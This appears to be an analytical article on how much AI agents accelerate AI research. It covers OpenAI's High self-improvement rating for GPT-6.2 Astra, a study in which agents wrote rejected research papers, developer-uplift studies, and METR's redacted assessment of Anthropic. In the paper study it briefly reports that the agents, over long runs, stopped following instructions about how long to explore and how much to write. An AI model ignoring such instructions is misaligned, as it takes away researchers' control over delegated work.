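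Success on real tasks is a better measure than running time. In September, OpenAI said that its agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, but Naam read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. The November figures make that reading harder to defend, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If Naam was right about the period up to July, most of that gain must have come between July and October.

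The rise still calls for caution, because the tasks that researchers hand over may have changed. That could have pushed the rate up, or down if growing trust led them to delegate harder work. In the September analysis, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome its software could not determine, which probably excluded much of the work in which the hard part is telling whether the answer is right.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High"

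OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a category for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches the higher Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, or if it causes a lasting speed-up in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

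In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed none of that family's three models at High. On 17 November, the company published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, as below that level. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to outside users. The writer Zvi quotes the card's descriptions of the five tests behind the decision:

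- finding out why experiments at OpenAI had failed, from their code and logs;
- writing a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version;
- reducing the time needed to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a set level of accuracy;
- improving a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget of time and computing power;
- building models for data-science competitions, ranked against reference solutions.

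Zvi calls Astra's gain on the NanoGPT test a huge jump and an example of how quickly a model can go from little help to very useful. He thinks the five tests are too few to give a good picture alone, but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model internally. He also wishes OpenAI had looked harder at the scores that fell.

OpenAI also polled 28 of its researchers, and 27 preferred working with its newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This comparison closely matches the definition of High, but the poll was small and the choice hypothetical, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

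In each of the five tests, the model has to improve a number or find a known answer. Such tests suit a threshold that describes an engineer's assistant, so the rating is reasonable. But a model could pass all five and still be unable to choose a worthwhile question or recognise that an experiment proves nothing.

### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful test of those abilities. Researchers had previously submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers did not know who had written them. A few were accepted, including one of three that the AI Scientist-v2 system submitted to a 2025 workshop. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected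 if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead found two research teams with unpublished NeurIPS submissions. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, then asked members of the original team to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. One question was about the structure of the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was given before.

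Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing credits for experiments, its own computer, and full access to the web. Each could start sub-agents, including one that reviewed the paper without seeing the work behind it, and could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The original deadline was five days. When the agents submitted papers that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", the researchers gave them another day. People also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice on the research.

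The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the first paper's experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second paper showed only that a few signals from inside the model did not work, but concluded that none could. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

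The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced finished papers, so their failures did not come from a lack of engineering skill. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches.

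The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tested six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dropped them all within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally new approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage.

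In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing sub-agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also trusted the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools too much. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and over the long run they stopped following instructions about how long to explore and how much to write. The team spent over a hundred hours studying the logs to find these patterns, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of its members.

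Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to a different model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, which did little better. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses, and had little left when it found one worth testing at scale. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it also made no original contribution.

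Two papers and three main runs are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit something and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These limitations don't make it likely that the papers were better than the graders judged, since the AI reviewers had the same main complaints. But the models tested are now out of date. The study could not use Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out afterwards.

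### Why a score helps so much

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a problem in AI safety that had a very different result. The question was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic set a floor, which was the weak model's own performance, and a ceiling, which was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

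share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and designed every experiment themselves.

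Two people work roughly 80 hours in a week, so the agents had about ten times as much working time. The gap in results is still striking. Anthropic called this an open-ended project, but Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks that a program can grade. Both descriptions are partly true, because the agents could choose any method, but people chose the problem and how to score it.

The score matters because it lets an agent succeed by trying many ideas. Suppose each idea has a 2% chance of working, independent of the others. If an agent tries 100 ideas, there is an 87% chance that at least one works, and the agent can identify it if the score is reliable. Without a way to tell the ideas apart, the agent has to pick one at random, and its chance of picking one that works stays at 2% however many it generates.

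When good ideas are rare, an agent that judges ideas fairly accurately can still accept mostly bad ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 ideas are good, and the agent accepts 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. It accepts 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones, so only about one in six of the ideas it keeps is good. A researcher with better judgement can get further with far fewer attempts, which may be why the agents on the two papers gained so little from running hundreds of experiments.

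Scores also help with reinforcement learning, so agents have had far more practice at making code faster than at deciding whether a finding is interesting. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might supply the missing score, since the reviewers consistently rejected the agents' papers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can recognise good research or would reject anything.

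How much this weakness slows AI development depends on how much of the work resembles the research behind a conference paper. Anthropic argues that big new ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier development needs open-ended research.

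Anthropic's argument is plausible for a large part of the work, because AI companies have many numbers to improve, from training speed to test scores. It is weaker for deciding what to scale up. Although the agents' method for supervising a stronger model closed nearly the whole gap on small models, it did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models. An agent can run hundreds of checks a week on small models, but testing an idea at full size may take a large and expensive training run, so someone has to choose which few ideas to try.

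## How much agents speed up people's work

When agents write the code but people still choose the questions and judge the results, the project as a whole speeds up less than the coding does. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. With an uplift of 2, two weeks of work takes one week.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the basic limit. It comes from computing, where engineers can often speed up only part of a calculation, but it fits any job of that kind. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes *S* times faster:

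*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project takes 24 hours, half of it coding, and agents make the coding 12 times faster. The coding now takes one hour instead of 12, so the project takes 13 hours and is about 1.85 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the other 12 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

The law assumes that people do the same tasks as before, in the same proportions, and that the rest of the work takes no longer. In practice, someone has to check the agents' output, and if that added three hours to the project, the uplift would fall from 1.85 to 1.5. For a similar reason, METR (2026) warns that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably take longer to fix.

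People can also get a larger speedup than the formula predicts by changing what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. If AI speeds up the pull requests, she can write more of them in the same four hours.

Her uplift then depends on which day's work one measures. Amdahl's law gives the uplift for a typical day's tasks from before AI. The uplift is higher for the tasks she does now, because it counts all the hours the extra pull requests would have taken by hand. The gain in the value of her work lies between those two figures if she divides her time sensibly.

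| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 12 times | 1.85 | 3.46 | 6.5 |

The last row extends METR's method to the 12-fold case. The value column assumes, for illustration, that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. If every pull request needed its own document, the 12-fold speed-up would increase her output only 1.85-fold, the figure given by Amdahl's law. If a pull request could fully replace a document, she would stop writing documents and produce 12 times as much.

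A research team can similarly gain a larger speedup than the formula predicts. When coding takes little time, the team can test ten versions of an idea instead of one and may find a good version it would have missed. But it needs enough computing power to run the experiments and enough time to interpret the results.

### METR's trials with developers

In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. They overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it had made them roughly 20% faster.

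The tools in that trial were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown it found no longer applies. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured still matters, because many later figures rely on people's own estimates.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

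The results are hard to interpret because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant.

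A trial can miss the whole gain from AI if it leaves out a single task. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI does not speed up and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, an uplift of 1.9. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, it will show no uplift.

Developers also struggled to record their hours when they did other work while an agent ran. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. In its February progress report, it concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, but the trial cannot show by how much.

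### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies based on company records avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

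The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed to that increase, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is that output rose to 1.46 times its previous level. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

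The estimated effect depends on the method. Two stricter comparisons put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time, because they treat much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 as something that would have happened without adoption.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

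Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end. Even so, pull requests labelled AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developer.

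The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain later.

### From written code to released software

A pull request is an intermediate step towards released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the software that developers release. They examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, including people who adopted agents up to December 2025. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because a developer from the same period might have been using AI without it showing in the data.

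The study covers autocomplete (which suggests code as a person types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The multiples below combine the effects of all three.

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

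Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI to test whether developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers adopted a paid GitHub plan, and rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. The effect of AI is much too large for busy periods to explain all of it.

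The 180%, however, is the sum of three separate estimates (36%, 109% and 34%), and the first comes from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022, a different group from those who later adopted agents. It also averages each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to three raises the average a lot. For the most active quarter of developers, the same sum is only about 90%. The 30% for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release themselves.

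To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A*, output at the next rises by a factor *G*:

*G* = (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. A value near zero means the two must be used together in nearly fixed proportions. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so human effort is hard to replace.

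Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. Applying the formula with those values five times, from lines of code up to releases, gives a predicted 9% increase in releases, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. In the model, even an unlimited supply of code would increase releases by only about 9%, because people's effort at the later stages would stay the same.

The model is simple and assumes that people do not move their effort to the stages that need it. Agents also do better than it predicts, because they help with commits and pull requests as well as lines of code. As agents take over later stages, more of the gain should reach the finished product.

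Releases are an imperfect measure of output, too, because a team that publishes every month may put more into each release without publishing more often. However, Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. Most had gained new apps faster since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either many of the extra apps had little value, or users had not yet found them.

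The two studies suggest different reasons why uplift grows over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. The gains of Claude Code's earliest users rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out, while those of early autocomplete users, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. The study by He and colleagues emphasises each developer's accumulated use, but they could not separate its effect from that of new models. When they put a made-up release date into their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Each new generation of models should raise uplift quickly if better models are the main cause, but people's gains will lag behind the models if practice matters more.

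### Why people's own estimates run high

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. This may be because people work three times as fast on the tasks they now choose, but many of those tasks are worth little. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for some data, which would have taken far longer without AI but matters little to the project.

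METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it easy. Such tasks can account for much of the time that AI appears to save. In one set of eight pull requests by a METR employee, the equivalent of three and a half would not have been made without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

People also exaggerate their speedup because they remember the part of the day in which AI helped. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, at 4 times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. METR (2026) calculates that her uplift for the whole day is 2.5, because the same work would have taken 20 hours without AI. If she already spent half her time coding before she had the agent, her uplift on that old workload is only 1.6.

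METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff. For each person, it divided a language model's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once, not counting sub-agents, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR treats the ratios as loose upper limits on the speedup because the sessions leave out work done without AI and the model tended to overestimate how long people would need.

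METR's employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR (2026) also called Anthropic's staff polls weak evidence, partly because of their small samples and how they framed the question.

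Nobody knows how much such reports overstate the speedup. The only study METR found that had collected both estimates and measurements from the same developers was its own 2025 trial. Since then, developers may have become better at judging the speedup, or worse because they now seldom work without AI and have little to compare it with.

### The likely range in late 2026

All of these measurements end by April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so any figure for late 2026 is partly a guess. Agents plausibly multiply the value that experienced developers produce by 1.3 to 2.5. The low end matches the rise in releases with the tools of 2025, and newer models have probably increased the effect. The high end is what the median respondent in METR's survey expected for March 2027, and such estimates have tended to be too high. The figure of 1.46 from He and colleagues came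 from a company with unusually favourable conditions, but the tools have improved since April. The most likely figure is therefore between 1.5 and 2, though a person who runs many agents on well-specified work may exceed that.

AI laboratories have some advantages over ordinary software companies. Their staff can use new models before the public can, and much of their code is recent. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects the rise was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

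Other differences suggest a smaller gain. Laboratories employ very productive engineers, and on GitHub the most active developers gained the least in percentage terms. Research also includes more work that agents do badly, such as choosing questions, and experiments must wait for computing power. Even a true twofold uplift in people's work would therefore not double the pace of AI progress.

The company in He and colleagues' study attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by April 2026, yet the study's preferred estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46. Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May is therefore compatible with a modest gain.

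AI developers seem to face the same shortage of reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human review generally declined as signs of AI-written code increased, and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request. The laboratories keep their most important code private and may review it more strictly. If they do, checking will take up more of the time that agents save.

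## Measurements of faster progress inside the laboratories

How much faster people work with AI is only an indirect guide to how fast AI models improve. METR measured the pace of model improvement directly at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, it released an assessment concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Zvi's long extracts from the assessment include METR's warning that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

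### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, sample tasks, and records of what agents had spent on those tasks. They also saw data on training compute, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and data use, headcount, and which employees had produced which advances. They had records of the code that some research teams wrote and of spending on running agents, as well as surveys in which each team estimated its gains from AI. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones.

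Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met with METR often, collected data and ran analyses. METR therefore relied on the company it was examining for much of its information. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

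METR had reasons to expect no marked acceleration. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so one would probably require some other input to grow very fast. After seeing the internal evidence, the team still disagreed, but most members came to accept a doubling. METR explains this in its summary of the assessment, which uncutnews.ch reprints in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

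### From two slopes to a factor of 1.9

The central figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers the company's internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The estimated new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was 14 points a year, for example, the new rate would be about 27, with an interval from 21 to 39. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

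This estimate is firmer than the 4.3-fold rise in slope that Anthropic calculated for Claude Mythos Preview in April, because it covers a full year and several more models. Anthropic had not released three of them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October.

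The confidence interval reflects only the scatter in the scores under one method of analysis. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

Suppose a company's best model gained 10 points in one year, 18 in the next and 27 in the third. The acceleration in the third year depends on which earlier period is the baseline, so the same scores can support such different factors.

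| Baseline | Old rate | Acceleration in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 14 points a year | 1.9 times |
| Year 2 only | 18 points a year | 1.5 times |
| Year 1 only | 10 points a year | 2.7 times |

The date of the bend can matter just as much, as it did in Anthropic's calculation for Mythos Preview. The choice of benchmarks and one unusually strong model can have similar effects.

### Why the industry as a whole shows less

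According to Lorica, the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. Anthropic may have been catching up. A company behind the leaders can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, and it slows down once it reaches the front. On Epoch's public index, Claude Opus 4.6 was behind OpenAI's best model in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 was among the leaders by November, which fits this explanation. If catching up explains the gap, 1.4 is the better guide to AI as a whole, and some of Anthropic's extra speed is temporary.

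Alternatively, Anthropic may get more from AI than its rivals do, because its agents are better at research or its staff use them more. The 1.9 would then be right for Anthropic, and the 1.4 would mix one fast company with several slower ones. The slower companies might reach Anthropic's pace as their own agents improved.

If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should fall back towards that of its rivals over the next year. If it gains more from AI than they do, it should pull further ahead.

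The comparison may also be uneven, because METR could include Anthropic's unreleased models but had no similar access to those of OpenAI or Google for this assessment. If those companies also had stronger unreleased models, 1.4 would be too low for the industry. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the acceleration is visible only if one counts internal models.

### Ruling out computing power

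A steeper slope alone does not show whether AI's help caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause it.

Computing power can still matter without steepening the slope. If training compute multiplies by the same factor every year, it may add the same number of points to the index each year, which keeps the slope constant. For compute to steepen the slope, its growth rate would have to rise. METR had compute figures for many areas of training and could check for this.

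METR's finding is evidence against one popular explanation of the data. Todd suspected that an unusually large increase in training compute had produced Mythos Preview's high score. That may still be true of that model, but if METR is right, it cannot explain a whole year of faster progress. The finding does not show how much Anthropic gained from the computing power it used for experiments and for running agents. Some of that gain should count as part of AI's contribution anyway, since agents cannot help without computing power.

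### What "80% due to AI" amounts to

METR tentatively estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers the number very uncertain. The estimate does not mean that AI does 80% of the research.

If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it contributes 0.72 and other causes contribute 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic's pace would now be 1.18, so that help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18).

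This calculation leaves out some help that AI already gave researchers during the baseline period. If AI made progress 10% to 20% faster in those years, its total effect by October 2026 would be a factor of roughly 1.8 to 1.9.

The 80% figure remains a judgement, because METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that worked without AI. The staff records and efficiency data could narrow down the other explanations, but a company may also speed up because it hires well or has a run of good ideas. METR lists such factors among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

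METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and the timing supports this. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development as late as February 2026. Anthropic attributed the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview to human research. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's share of the acceleration grew over time.

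The causes of the steeper slope therefore probably changed during the year. If a temporary boost from catching up faded while AI's help increased, the index could have risen at a fairly constant rate. A single slope for the whole year would then understate how much AI's contribution had grown by October.

### Polls that put the gain at twelvefold

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Infobae explains that people answered them with little effort, and that one person's gain is different from an acceleration of the whole company.

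Some people had already questioned earlier figures. On LessWrong, wunan quoted a thread about an Anthropic system card (the safety report released with a new model) in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The thread's author suspected these numbers were inflated. The figure later reported for Mythos Preview was 4 times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took the fourfold gain literally. It would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, in each hour. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Read literally, a factor of 12 would make a 40-hour week with AI worth 480 hours without it, or nearly three months of ordinary work.

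For comparison, the median technical worker in METR's survey thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Looking back, the same group estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 a year earlier. The people at Anthropic had better models and answered months later, but the gap is so large that the way the company asked probably explains part of it.

Even if some work really did go 12 times faster, progress overall might only double in speed. By Amdahl's law, if about 55% of the work of improving a model went 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go twice as fast. The slow part could include training runs, which take time however quickly someone writes the code for them. Even if the fast part took no time at all, the work would go only 2.2 times as fast overall.

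METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but the polls provide little support for that particular figure because they would fit either end of METR's range. A 12-fold gain on a quarter of the work would give an overall factor of 1.3, and the same gain on 73% of the work would give a factor of 3.

### Mostly assistance, and no clear obstacle

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that this would change soon. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and one of its co-founders, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

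This finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but both can be true if agents run many smaller projects while people keep control of the main training effort. A person supervises the work that Claude leads, and the 26% need not include the parts that matter most to the next model.

This distinction matters for the claim that autonomous agents are accelerating AI development, because METR measured the speed-up in research teams that include people and use agents heavily. The result shows much less about how fast agents would progress without people. When Kirgis and colleagues left agents alone with two research questions, experts rejected the papers the agents produced.

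METR also looked for obstacles that might stop further progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in better algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data. It therefore sees a significant risk that more capable models will speed up progress further.

METR is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. Zvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot judge it. Even without an obvious obstacle, the speed-up might not sustain itself, because that depends on how quickly research becomes harder.

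### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the findings did depend on the removed material.

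METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not clearly describe some of the removals without revealing the sensitive information. In its summary, METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR.

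The argument is reasonable for research methods. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, every competitor would benefit from a description of it. The argument is weaker for figures that would help outsiders judge the size or cause of the speed-up without revealing how to reproduce it. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

Zvi thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR is more cautious in its summary, where it writes that much of the removed evidence allows several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it into one picture. An outside reader who saw everything might therefore become either more or less convinced. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

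METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them. A critical evaluator could lose that access, which is a reason for some caution, though METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports and kept working with the company.

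A newer arrangement limits Anthropic's control somewhat. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined removals from what the METR employees publish about risks and incidents, and METR can dispute those removals in public. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. Experts told Reuters they still worried about evaluators' independence, because AI companies choose who evaluates them.

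### How Anthropic's own account changed

Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports on the dangers its models might pose, including speeding up AI research too much. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could automate it fully. METR had described a very similar possibility in November.

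The February report also relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see. METR noted in an updated version of the review that this evidence included internal tests of research ability, a staff survey, and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests. Once a model passes nearly everything in such a test, the test can no longer show what the model cannot do.

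METR read both the public August report and a private version. Boston 25 News quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Anthropic's later system cards gave higher and more definite figures, which Zvi and Infobae report.

| Statement | Date in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
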